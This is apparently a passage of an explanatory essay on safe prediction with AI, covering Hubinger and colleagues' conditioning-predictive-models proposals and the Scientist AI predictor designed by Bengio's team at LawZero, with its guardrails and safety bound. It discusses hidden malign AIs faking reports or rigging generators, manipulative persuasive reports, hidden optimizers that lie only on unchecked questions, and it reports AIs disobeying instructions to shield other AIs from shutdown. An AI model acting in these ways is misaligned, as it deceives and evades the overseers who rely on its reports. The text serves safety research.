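One way to avoid predicting the output of future AIs is to ask only about the next few days or weeks, when there is little time for anyone to build a dangerous one. This works for modest requests, such as a typical forum post from next week, but not for a full solution to the alignment problem, because its sudden appearance would again be evidence of a hidden AI.

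For longer projects, the prompt could describe events that slow AI development. Hubinger and colleagues mention the destruction of chip factories, a collapse of supply chains, a sharp rise in the price of computing power and a catastrophic solar flare. In their most extreme example, some AI safety researchers survive a nuclear war and then work for decades without the risk of anyone building a powerful AI. The war is hypothetical, but people in the real world can use the findings that the model predicts these researchers would write.

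The event must be disruptive but not too improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for a solution from 20 years in the future. The model assigns a 10% chance that people find one by then. It also assigns a 10% chance that somebody builds a malign AI by then, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that such an AI already exists in secret. Any malign AI would match the prompt.

| Event described in the prompt | Chance that a malign AI is the author |
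|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A disaster with a probability of 10% | 1% |
| A disaster with a probability of 1% | 9% |
| A disaster with a probability of 0.01% | 91% |

The last three rows assume that the disaster would stop all AI development and that only an AI already in hiding could fake reports of it. Adding a fairly likely disaster makes the prompt much safer. But if the disaster is very unlikely, a hidden AI becomes the most likely explanation for the reports, and the prompt is more dangerous than one with no disaster. The floor on safe prompts therefore applies to these prompts too.

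A user could also accept that the predicted author might be an AI and try to make the model predict a well-behaved one. The prompt might contain announcements that every major AI company has adopted a safer way of building AI, such as whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). It could also describe better cooperation between companies and more thorough testing than exist today.

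This approach requires the user to know which methods are safe. If the model assigns a method some chance of working, news reports of its success should raise that chance. If the model assigns it almost no chance, it will treat the same reports as the result of mistakes or manipulation. A user who knew of a safe method could also build the AI that way, although a prompt can describe more caution than real companies have shown. Hubinger and colleagues think the approach is more useful as a backup, in case a prompt meant to exclude all AIs fails.

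### Training only on text from before capable AI

Another option is to stop the training data at an early date and ask only about the years between that date and the present. The floor then depends on the probability the model assigns to a malign AI having secretly existed at the early date. If that probability is one in 100 million instead of one in 10,000, the user can ask for text that is 10,000 times less probable at the same risk.

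Developers would rather use all their data and write prompts set in an earlier time. But a model trained on text up to 2022 has learned that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt reports one, the model might continue it as fiction or as a record that an AI has tampered with.

Telling a model to forget doesn't seem to solve this. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells a model its memory ends on December 31 of a certain year and that it must assume it learned nothing later. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only by cause and effect. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models trained in the present may project modern assumptions and styles onto the past, however carefully people prompt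 or tune them.

Researchers have trained models from scratch on old text, mostly to study history and to test whether a model can anticipate later discoveries. The talk *Vintage Large Language Models* calls these "vintage" models and notes that a 2019 cutoff is much easier than a 1900 cutoff, for which there is less text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It was the largest vintage model its makers knew of in April 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913.

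Luo and colleagues also tested how well cutoffs limit such models' knowledge. They took events from Wikipedia's timelines, asked each model about them, and used a Gemini model to judge the answers. The table counts an answer as correct if it contained accurate information that wasn't in the question, even if the year was wrong. The last column gives the base models' scores on easy school science questions.

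| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff described correctly | Events after the cutoff described correctly | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 56% |

The small numbers in the fifth column are encouraging, but they partly reflect the models' weak memory. A model that can describe only a fifth of the events it was supposed to read about will also fail to describe much of what leaked in. The more capable models in the table leaked more.

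Later text still gets into the training data. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to library records, which can date a journal by the year the series began, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. Talkie has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Its developers had built a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but it missed some. Old books can also contain modern introductions and footnotes.

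Conventional scanning software also makes many errors when it reads old print. As a result, a model trained on its transcriptions achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer AI-based software reads old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts.

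During post-training, Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its responses and then fine-tuned it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shaped its behavior anachronistically, and a smaller version ended up speaking in lists, like a modern web article. This may be a minor flaw for a historian, but for a user who wants to predict only people, it is worse than a stray fact about Roosevelt, because it trains the model on an AI's preferences and prose.

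Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed each example response to use only words from the historical passage it came from, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any response that broke this rule, but Claude Opus still wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples.

These models are far too weak for the work that Hubinger and colleagues have in mind. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, scored 77% on the science questions in the table. Levine and colleagues also trained a model on modern web text with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. It did better than Talkie on average, even after they removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. Given a few examples of Python code, their historical models could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Training text that ends in 1930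 also contains nothing about the AI systems whose safety the model would be asked to research.

A cutoff shortly before capable chatbots appeared would be more useful. Luo and colleagues cite families of models, built mainly for financial research, with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024. The largest has 4 billion parameters. Text from the 2010s is plentiful and already digital, so developers could build much bigger models, but these would lack everything people have written since. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text for Talkie's successors, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

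A clever enough historical model might still guess that it exists and favor histories that lead to its own creation. Talkie isn't that capable yet. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's makers, said that as far as his team could tell, such models aren't smart enough to work out their own cutoff dates.

### Removing what AIs wrote

Developers could keep recent data and delete only the documents that AIs wrote. The model would then train on many documents about AI systems but none written by them. It might learn that AI output never appears in its data, and so predict every document as if a person had written it, even when conditioned on a world full of AIs. This differs from the filtering that Tice and colleagues tried, which removed text about AI regardless of who wrote it.

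Hubinger and colleagues point out that the lesson "never predict an AI" no longer fits the training data if any AI text remains in it. With the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for an open detector, AI text would remain on about 12% of English pages. Frontier models are better detectors. The best one in the test by Desai and colleagues caught 97% of fully AI-written documents. If a model caught AI text at that rate and wrongly removed almost no human pages, about 1.4% of the remaining pages would contain AI text. But running such a model on billions of pages would be expensive, and documents written jointly by people and AIs are harder to classify.

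Even a 1.4% share is too much for demanding requests. In the earlier chess example, if computers had played 1.4% of the recorded games instead of 5%, a game of the requested strength would still have about a 99% chance of having been played by a computer. Filtering makes AI authors less likely across the corpus, but a demanding prompt selects the kind of text that the remaining AIs are best at.

It is also unclear what a model would learn from a perfectly filtered corpus, since nobody knows how to control what it infers about how developers collected its data. A third problem, which Hubinger and colleagues think may be fatal, is that a malign superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants. Their text would pass any filter for AI writing because humans would have written it.

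### Many small requests

A user could divide a large problem into parts and ask for each one separately. People could plausibly finish each part in a short time, so no single request would strongly suggest an AI author. This works only if the answers don't build on each other, because a month of research appearing overnight is improbable, and another month of research that builds on it is even less likely.

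Suppose people would produce each part with a probability of one in 100, and the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a hidden malign AI. The risk for a single request is about 1%. If the user pastes the first answer into the next prompt, people would produce both parts one time in 10,000, and the risk rises to 50%. A third part raises it to 99%. By contrast, twelve separate requests carry a combined risk of about 11% if the risks are independent.

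Separate runs are safer than a chain, but the risk still adds up. If each independent run has a 1% chance of a bad result, the user should expect about one bad result in 100 runs. Most research also consists of steps that depend on earlier ones, so people would have to read the separate answers and do much of the remaining work themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that repeating each request and taking a majority vote might help. If each of three independent answers has a 1% chance of coming from a malign AI, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. However, the vote requires comparing the answers, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays. A bad answer must also do no damage before the vote, and a model predicting a malign AI might write an attempt to hack the computer it runs on.

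The user could start by asking how to prompt a predictor safely. People are more likely to make progress on this smaller question than to solve the whole alignment problem, so an answer is more likely to come from a person than from an AI. The user still needs a safe prompt for this first question, and the predicted researchers might reply that they know of no safe method. A company that had used up its lead over competitors building the predictor would learn this too late.

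### Proofs and modest requests

If users can't be sure who the author is, they could restrict what the author may write. A program could reject everything except formal proofs that a computer has checked, which are valid even if a malign AI wrote them.

Hubinger and colleagues are skeptical because hardly anything that people want from a powerful AI can take the form of a computer-checked proof. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but it can't check that the assumptions describe a real AI system or that the theorem captures what people mean by "safe". The checking program might also have flaws, and people would presumably read the proof eventually.

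A simpler restriction is to never request anything better than people would probably write, so that the model has no particular reason to predict an AI. This limits the user to roughly human-level work, but that is no loss when the model can't do better anyway. Asking for a perfect solution makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, even if it can only write a mediocre solution.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a way to choose how improbable a prompt should be. The user writes a series of increasingly improbable prompts, perhaps from a student's essay to the life's work of a famous research group, checks the answers to each, and stops when they no longer improve. This is the most practical of the proposals because anybody with access to a model can try it. However, the user must be able to judge the answers, which is hardest when a safety proposal is flawed but looks sound.

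### Committing to ignore the answer

The proposal closest to the counterfactual oracle addresses a different danger, that the model will take its readers' reactions into account. The user wants the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its output. Simply describing such a world is risky because people have good reasons to use a powerful predictor. If everyone ignores it, something strange may have happened, such as a takeover by a malign AI.

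A random draw supplies an innocent explanation, in four steps.

1. The users commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator, ideally a quantum one, produces a certain number.
2. The model learns that they have made this commitment, or at least that they would be willing to.
3. A prompt describes people who have made the same commitment and states that the generator has produced the number.
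4. The model predicts what happens next in that world, where nobody reads what it wrote.

The number serves as an erasure. Because the real users have made the same commitment, a world containing people who have made it is not strange. If the number is truly random, a malign AI can't have arranged it.

The weakness is that the model's input contains only a statement that the number was random. Suppose the number comes up one time in 1,000. If the model rules out any influence on the generator, the draw is equally unlikely with or without a malign AI, and the odds of such an AI don't change. If the model predicts that a malign AI would have rigged the generator to produce that number, the statement multiplies those odds by about 1,000, which raises a probability of one in 10,000 to about 9%.

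A coin flip would only double the odds, and the users would have to throw away half of the model's answers to keep their commitment. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because its erasures really happen during training, so it doesn't have to rely on a description of one.

Hubinger and colleagues also worry that an improbable draw would suggest to the people being predicted that they are living in a simulation, and that they may then behave differently from real people.

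Hubinger and colleagues take more seriously the objection that people in the predicted world could still act on other predictors' forecasts of this model's output. The prompt would have to exclude every powerful AI, which is harder than excluding only malign ones. They are therefore generally pessimistic about prompts in which people ignore the model, and somewhat more hopeful about prompts that describe a world with no such models. One of them, Rubi Hudson, later worked on changing how developers score predictors instead.

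### The price of caution

All of these methods stop working near the limit of what people could do. Hubinger and colleagues put that limit at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a user asks for work beyond that limit, the model will almost certainly predict what an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first AI systems able to transform society will fall below the limit, and that users can get enough safety research from these systems to align the next generation by other means.

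Below the limit, the drawbacks are mostly inconveniences. A model that predicts a helpful person will, when asked, claim to be a person. That prediction is correct, but it would mislead a chatbot's customers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting a person who is pretending to be an AI, or using a second model to rewrite the answers. Both require unusual prompts, which bring back some of the danger. When a model reasons step by step, it must also predict a human reasoner at every step, because a prompt for excellent reasoning can lead it to predict an AI, just as a prompt for excellent chess does.

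Using only predictors is a much greater competitive disadvantage now than it was in early 2023, when *Conditioning Predictive Models* was published. The paper argued that the most capable systems owed most of their abilities to pretraining, and that fine-tuning might amount to another way of conditioning a predictor. It added that none of its safeguards apply if fine-tuning turns a model into something other than a predictor. Developers now train their strongest systems extensively with reinforcement learning and deploy them as agents, so a company that used only predictors would have to use a weaker product than its competitors.

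A careful company also can't protect itself from careless users elsewhere. Training a large model is expensive, but anyone with access to it can try a reckless prompt in seconds. Even an employee of the careful company might ask about their great-grandchildren, or share prices in the year they plan to retire, and read what the model predicts a malign AI would have written by then. Caution also takes time, and a competitor may build something dangerous in the meantime.

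Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless called conditioning "the safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models, compared with the alternatives of early 2023. Their main reason was that accurate prediction is a simple goal, which training seems more likely to instill than a complicated set of human values. The claim also assumes that the model predicts the output of one particular physical camera, and they think developers would need tools for examining the model's internals to be confident that it does.

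## Can a predictor be designed to be blinded and not to imitate?

A careful prompt can change whom a language model imitates, but the model still writes what somebody would write. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues propose a predictor called the Scientist AI that answers questions about the world directly. Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

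*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, criticizes pretraining for teaching a model to imitate people, including human drives such as self-preservation. It adds that text sampled from a model can behave like an agent even if the model has no goals, especially when the prompt sets a goal.

In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio pointed to AI systems that disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as reward-seeking but easy to explain as imitation, since people protect others like themselves. This is suggestive, but such systems have usually also been post-trained, so the cause is hard to isolate. The experiment by Tice and colleagues is more direct evidence because it varied only the pretraining text.

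### Recording who said what

In this design, a program first sorts every training record as either a fact or a communication act, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain place and time. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the data would record only that a named source claimed global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035.

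Whenever a record contains somebody claiming X, training makes the predictor treat the truth of X as one possible reason for the claim. The truth of X is a latent variable, which means the predictor can't observe it and has to estimate its probability. A component called the Explainer generates other possible reasons, such as the author lying or belonging to a group that believes X, and the predictor estimates the probability of each.

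Users can later ask either whether a claim is true or whether someone will say it. The predictor should give "The Earth is flat" a very low probability and "The Flat Earth Society will say that the Earth is flat" a high one. A base model can answer only the second kind of question.

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after combining a prior with all the data. If *P*₀ is the prior and *D*<sub>n</sub> is a dataset of *n* records, the right answer to a question *y* in a context *x* is

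*P*<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*<sub>n</sub>).

The prior favors shorter descriptions of how the world works. The loss must be zero only when the predictor gives the posterior probability for every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because only the prior, the data and the available models determine its answers, though those answers can still be wrong.

A language model gives a false claim a probability of 0.7 if 70 of 100 documents repeat it and the rest contradict it. A Bayesian predictor's answer depends on why people wrote those documents. Suppose the predictor starts at even odds, and each author judged the matter independently and was right 60% of the time. Each document in favor then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each document against divides them by 1.5. The final odds are 1.5<sup>40</sup>, or about 11 million to one, in favor of the false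 claim. But if the 70 documents all copied a single author, they count as one, and the odds are about 128,000 to one against it.

A predictor that separates claims from facts can therefore still adopt popular errors. To avoid them, it must also learn what leads people to make claims, or find contrary evidence among the measurements.

### A persuasive text by a malign AI

Suppose a malign AI publishes a report under a researcher's name, claiming that Method A, a way of training AI systems, is safe. It hopes developers will adopt the method. The training data would record that a page at a certain address, dated May 4, 2027 and signed "R. Lane", stated that Method A is safe.

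A base model that received the first half of the report would try to write the second half. Users of the Scientist AI could ask for the probability of several different statements:

| Statement | What its probability tells the user |
|---|---|
| "The report goes on to say that independent tests confirmed the result." | How the text probably continues |
| "Method A is safe." | Whether the claim is probably true |
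| "The author wanted readers to adopt an unsafe method." | Whether the text is probably manipulative |

These invented numbers illustrate the second and third answers. Before seeing the report, the predictor gives Method A a 20% chance of being safe. An honest author would have a 10% chance of producing such a convincing report if the method were safe and a 0.1% chance if it were not. A malign AI would produce it whether or not the method were safe.

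| Prior probability of a malign author | Probability that Method A is safe, after the report | Probability that the author is malign, after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 96% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 71% | 33% |
| 10% | 32% | 84% |

The user reads a probability and doesn't have to see the persuasive report, which removes one danger. But the probability the predictor assigns to the report having a malign author matters as much as it did for a language model. If that probability is too low, the predictor gives the report too much weight, and this can distort the answer the user reads. Ordinary training data may do little to correct the mistake.

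Users could also bring the imitation back. Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor close to its target would retain enough information to recover a language model's next-token probabilities. A program could then use those probabilities to write the rest of the malign AI's report. In their overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask questions only in the factual form, and never about the behavior of agents. This rule would block requests to imitate an expert, but taken literally, it would also block a forecast of a bank run, since depositors are agents.

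### What training may not reward

In consequence-invariant training, updates depend only on fixed data and a prior. Bengio and colleagues apply this requirement to the loss, the rule for updating the predictor, and the rule for choosing among checkpoints. None of the three may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause once people use them. This holds whether developers have observed those effects, predict them or want them.

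This rules out reinforcement learning from users' reactions. It also rules out keeping the checkpoint with the best forecasting record after deployment, because the newspaper's AI could achieve that record by helping to cause a bank run. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) says that anticipated effects are also a problem. If training rewarded a predictor for lowering its expected future errors, the predictor might learn to give biased answers that persuade engineers to provide more computing power.

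The predictor may still predict consequences, and it should be able to estimate how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed 90%. But the training program must not adjust the predictor by sending a signal back through the printed forecast. Results observed after deployment can enter the dataset for the next round of training as ordinary records.

Retraining could therefore still produce a feedback loop, like the one that moved a company's profit forecast from 6 towards 10.5. The Scientist AI has a better chance of detecting this, because if its records included both the published forecast and the resulting profit, it could learn that the forecast had raised the profit and work out what the profit would have been otherwise.

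### The formal version

The rules above concern the instructions in a training program. Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using relabelings of possible futures. A relabeling, written σ, must leave the past unchanged and preserve all prior probabilities. For a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, for instance, σ could exchange heads and tails. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if

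*Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*)

for every such relabeling and every question. The loss must be the same for a predictor and its relabeled version, and training must be equally likely to make a given update and the relabeled version of that update. A loss that gave a bonus whenever the published answers led to heads would fail, because the relabeled predictor would earn its bonus from tails.

The Bayesian posterior meets the condition. The dataset lies in the past, so relabeling doesn't change it, and relabeling preserves the prior by definition. This gives

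*P*<sub>n</sub>(σ*y* | σ*x*) = *P*₀(σ*x*, σ*y*, *D*<sub>n</sub>) / *P*₀(σ*x*, *D*<sub>n</sub>) = *P*₀(*x*, *y*, *D*<sub>n</sub>) / *P*₀(*x*, *D*<sub>n</sub>) = *P*<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*).

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. Its probability of moving right equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker without error. The table shows three ways of forecasting a move to the right.

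| Effect of the forecasts | Marker at −5 | Marker at 0 | Marker at +5 | Consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steering towards +10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steering towards 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

Swapping left and right is a valid relabeling here, so the forecasts at −5 and +5 must add up to 100%. This rules out steering towards +10 but not towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

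A larger gap is that most outcomes people care about have no such mirror image. A bank run and a calm month differ in probability and in what follows them, so no relabeling simply swaps the two. More complicated relabelings exist, because the random events behind both outcomes can be shuffled. How much these protect depends on how many of them a question in ordinary language can express, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyze. They also concede that the property would be hard to check by watching a system's answers.

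### Choosing an answer and checking it

Ordinary computer code around the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses what to publish. If publication can affect the outcome, the scaffold looks for a self-confirming forecast *q*, one for which

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, the system publishes *q*).

For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. The scaffold steers openly by picking one with a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that makes harm least likely, which here is 10%. A set-valued oracle would avoid the choice, while a language model might make it in a way nobody could see. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits to the least about the future. They add that getting accurate answers to questions of the form "what if you published *q*?" remains an open problem.

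A guardrail then decides whether to release the answer. People specify a harmful event *H*, and the predictor estimates its probability with and without the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if

logit *Q*(*H* | the system publishes *q*) − logit *Q*(*H* | the system publishes nothing) ≥ α,

where logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] is the logarithm of the odds and α is a threshold. Suppose *H* is a bank run, which has a 20% chance if the newspaper prints nothing, and α is 0.5. Printing 10% lowers the chance of a run and passes. Printing 90% raises the logit by 3.58, so the guardrail would withhold it.

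The same check could screen the actions of other AI systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a way to monitor frontier systems. In either use, the guardrail is only as good as the predictor's estimates of harm.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor that consistently underestimated harm could get dangerous answers past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

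P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

They count a predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. To define the two factors, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss.

- *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are still random, before training.
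- *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's dangerous share.

The proof takes one step. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most the product of the two factors, so the average share over all bands is too.

If at most one random predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training can multiply the share by a trillion, the bound is one, which every probability satisfies. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

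They argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail protects the users of a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to approve 100 bad messages to each, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> makes them all.

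The theorem doesn't require errors to be independent, but the striking number depends on that assumption. A single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, for instance if a predictor had learned that supportive-sounding messages are never harmful. If one predictor in 10,000 had that flaw, at least one in 10,000 would be dangerous. According to an appendix to the paper, the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes.

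The appendix also gives a finer bound for each band:

dangerous share ≤ exp(*K* + *K*<sub>μ</sub> + ln *N* − *d*Ψ).

*K* measures how strongly the features that training responds to, such as gradient size, single out dangerous predictors. *K*<sub>μ</sub> measures how strongly the random starting point already favors them, *N* is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm, and *d*Ψ measures how rare each pattern is. If *d*Ψ were 100, the bound would be about 10<sup>−26</sup> if the other terms added up to 40, but one if they added up to 100. Bengio and colleagues expect *d*Ψ to be much larger than the other terms because *d* grows with the number of questions the predictor can answer, while the others depend mainly on the particular harm.

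Much of the argument depends on *C*<sub>bad</sub>. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared a dangerous predictor to a winning strategy in the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play wins about once in 10<sup>200</sup> games. Yet Go programs routinely beat the best human players, because training rewards them for winning. The Scientist AI's training has no comparable reward for causing harm, so any increase in dangerous predictors would have to come from an accidental link with something that training does reward, such as accuracy. It is reasonable to expect a smaller increase than in Go, but the size of *C*<sub>bad</sub> can't be determined from this comparison.

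Developers could test the bound by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with nearly the same loss. This search would refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small if it found many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

### Assumptions and exclusions

Small values for both factors would still leave the safety case dependent on several other assumptions.

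- **The target is neutral.** Nobody has chosen the prior or the data so that an honest predictor would cause harm.
- **The data reveal the danger.** The theorem measures harm by the posterior, so it says nothing about a hazard that the data give no reason to expect.
- **Training asks about harm.** Questions of the kind the guardrail needs must make up a meaningful share of training.
- **Safe answers add up to safe use.** The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but the theorem's limit applies to a whole period of use.

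The last assumption can fail without any dishonesty. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, well below the threshold, and the effects add up. After 1,000 answers, the probability of the disaster would have risen from, say, one in 10,000 to 69%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

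The safety case covers only hidden goals inside a single predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also doesn't cover interactions between predictors, which caused problems for counterfactual oracles when two firms forecast the same profit.

The design only partly rules out knowledge that the predictor has but can't put into words. In the diamond example, a network might represent internally that the thief has taken the diamond but have no way to say so. The design requires the Explainer to state its reasons in ordinary language and makes those reasons count towards the prediction, but this doesn't cover knowledge that is never stated. Bengio argued in his talk that a guardrail can still work, because confident answers should be reliable even if the predictor sometimes answers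 "unknown" when it has the relevant knowledge. The guardrail can refuse any action whose safety is unknown.

### Objections and replies

A predictor might contain a hidden optimizer, a part of the network that plans towards a goal of its own. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, which discusses predictors in general, argues that accurate prediction may favor consequentialists, meaning systems that choose outputs for the effects those outputs will have. A commenter objected that developers just fit predictors to past observations and extrapolate. The reply was that the model with the best fit is still likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than rules of thumb.

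Bengio and colleagues answer that a harmful optimizer would either appear in the Explainer's stated reasons, where people could find it, or have to make coordinated errors, which raise the loss and should be rare. The weak point is that a real training run can include only a tiny fraction of possible questions, so an optimizer that answered those honestly and lied only on others would not be penalized. The theorem allows for such predictors but relies on their being rare.

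A different worry is that factual data is scarce. Outside mathematics and measurement, nearly everything in the corpus is a communication act, so the predictor rarely sees a confirmed fact about, say, people's motives. "X is true" might come to mean "experts would say X", which explains most writing about as well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many statements, measurements and translations at once, so a distorted meaning would fit the whole body of evidence less well. They present this as an assumption for experiments to check. Asked after his talk what might prove hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning and suggested testing for it by comparing how the predictor and a normal language model use words. That would catch odd meanings, though it might miss errors that both systems share.

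Critics also doubt that the design could keep up with its competitors. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an independent critique posted online, argues that actively seeking information is the best way to do science, and that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. A commenter replied that an AI can learn a lot about causes from simple assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The predictor could also learn from records of past experiments. It wouldn't seek out the next experiment by itself, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as part of the design. If two theories fit the data equally well, the predictor averages over them.

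LawZero proposes to address the competitive problem by adding agency outside the predictor. A scaffold could use the predictor to find which of several actions would probably achieve a user's goal without causing harm, and then take that action. One danger, anticipated in the critique, is that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend a plan that includes building an agent. Even if the predictor only assigns probabilities to plans, a program that searches for the highest probability will tend to find the predictor's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 50,000 different ones has a 99% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor should therefore also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system can reject a question when the answer is unreliable.

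The cost is uncertain. Bengio says that the new system can use the same raw data and much of the same technology as current models. But the design starts from a random network, so developers couldn't build on an existing language model, and they would have to sort trillions of tokens into facts and claims. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio called the commercial pressure to automate work with agents "irresistible".

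The critique's other objection is that training on human data brings back a model that can play a malicious character. Contextualization addresses this by letting users ask about the world without having the model play anyone. Whether this works has to be tested, and Bengio and colleagues' paper reports no experiments. The paper also specifies what the sorting program must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. If developers used a language model to do the sorting, that model's judgments could shape the new predictor, much as Claude's preferences shaped Talkie. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as underway, and in July LawZero proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

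### What an ordinary language model already satisfies

Pretraining already meets the part of the design that concerns consequences, but not the part that concerns imitation.

| Part of the Scientist AI design | Base model during pretraining |
|---|---|
| The loss depends only on fixed data | Yes |
| Nobody selects models by results after deployment | Yes, if developers choose checkpoints only by their loss on fixed text |
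| The best answer is the probability that a statement is true | No, it is the probability that a token comes next |
| The data separate claims from facts | No, although tags with the true date and source would help |
| The predictor learns what publishing an answer would cause | Not as a separate kind of question |
| A guardrail checks answers before release | No, but developers can add one |

The pretraining loss satisfies the formal symmetry condition. Relabeling doesn't change the past, including the corpus, so a predictor and its relabeled version have the same loss. For the same reason, the condition does little to determine how a base model will answer questions about the future. The first two rows of the table no longer hold once a model is trained on human ratings.

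Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment: fine-tuning an existing language model with their data and loss. The result wouldn't be a true Scientist AI, since it would inherit whatever the language model had learned by imitation. But comparing it with the original model could show whether separating claims from facts makes a predictor's answers safer and its reasoning more accurate.
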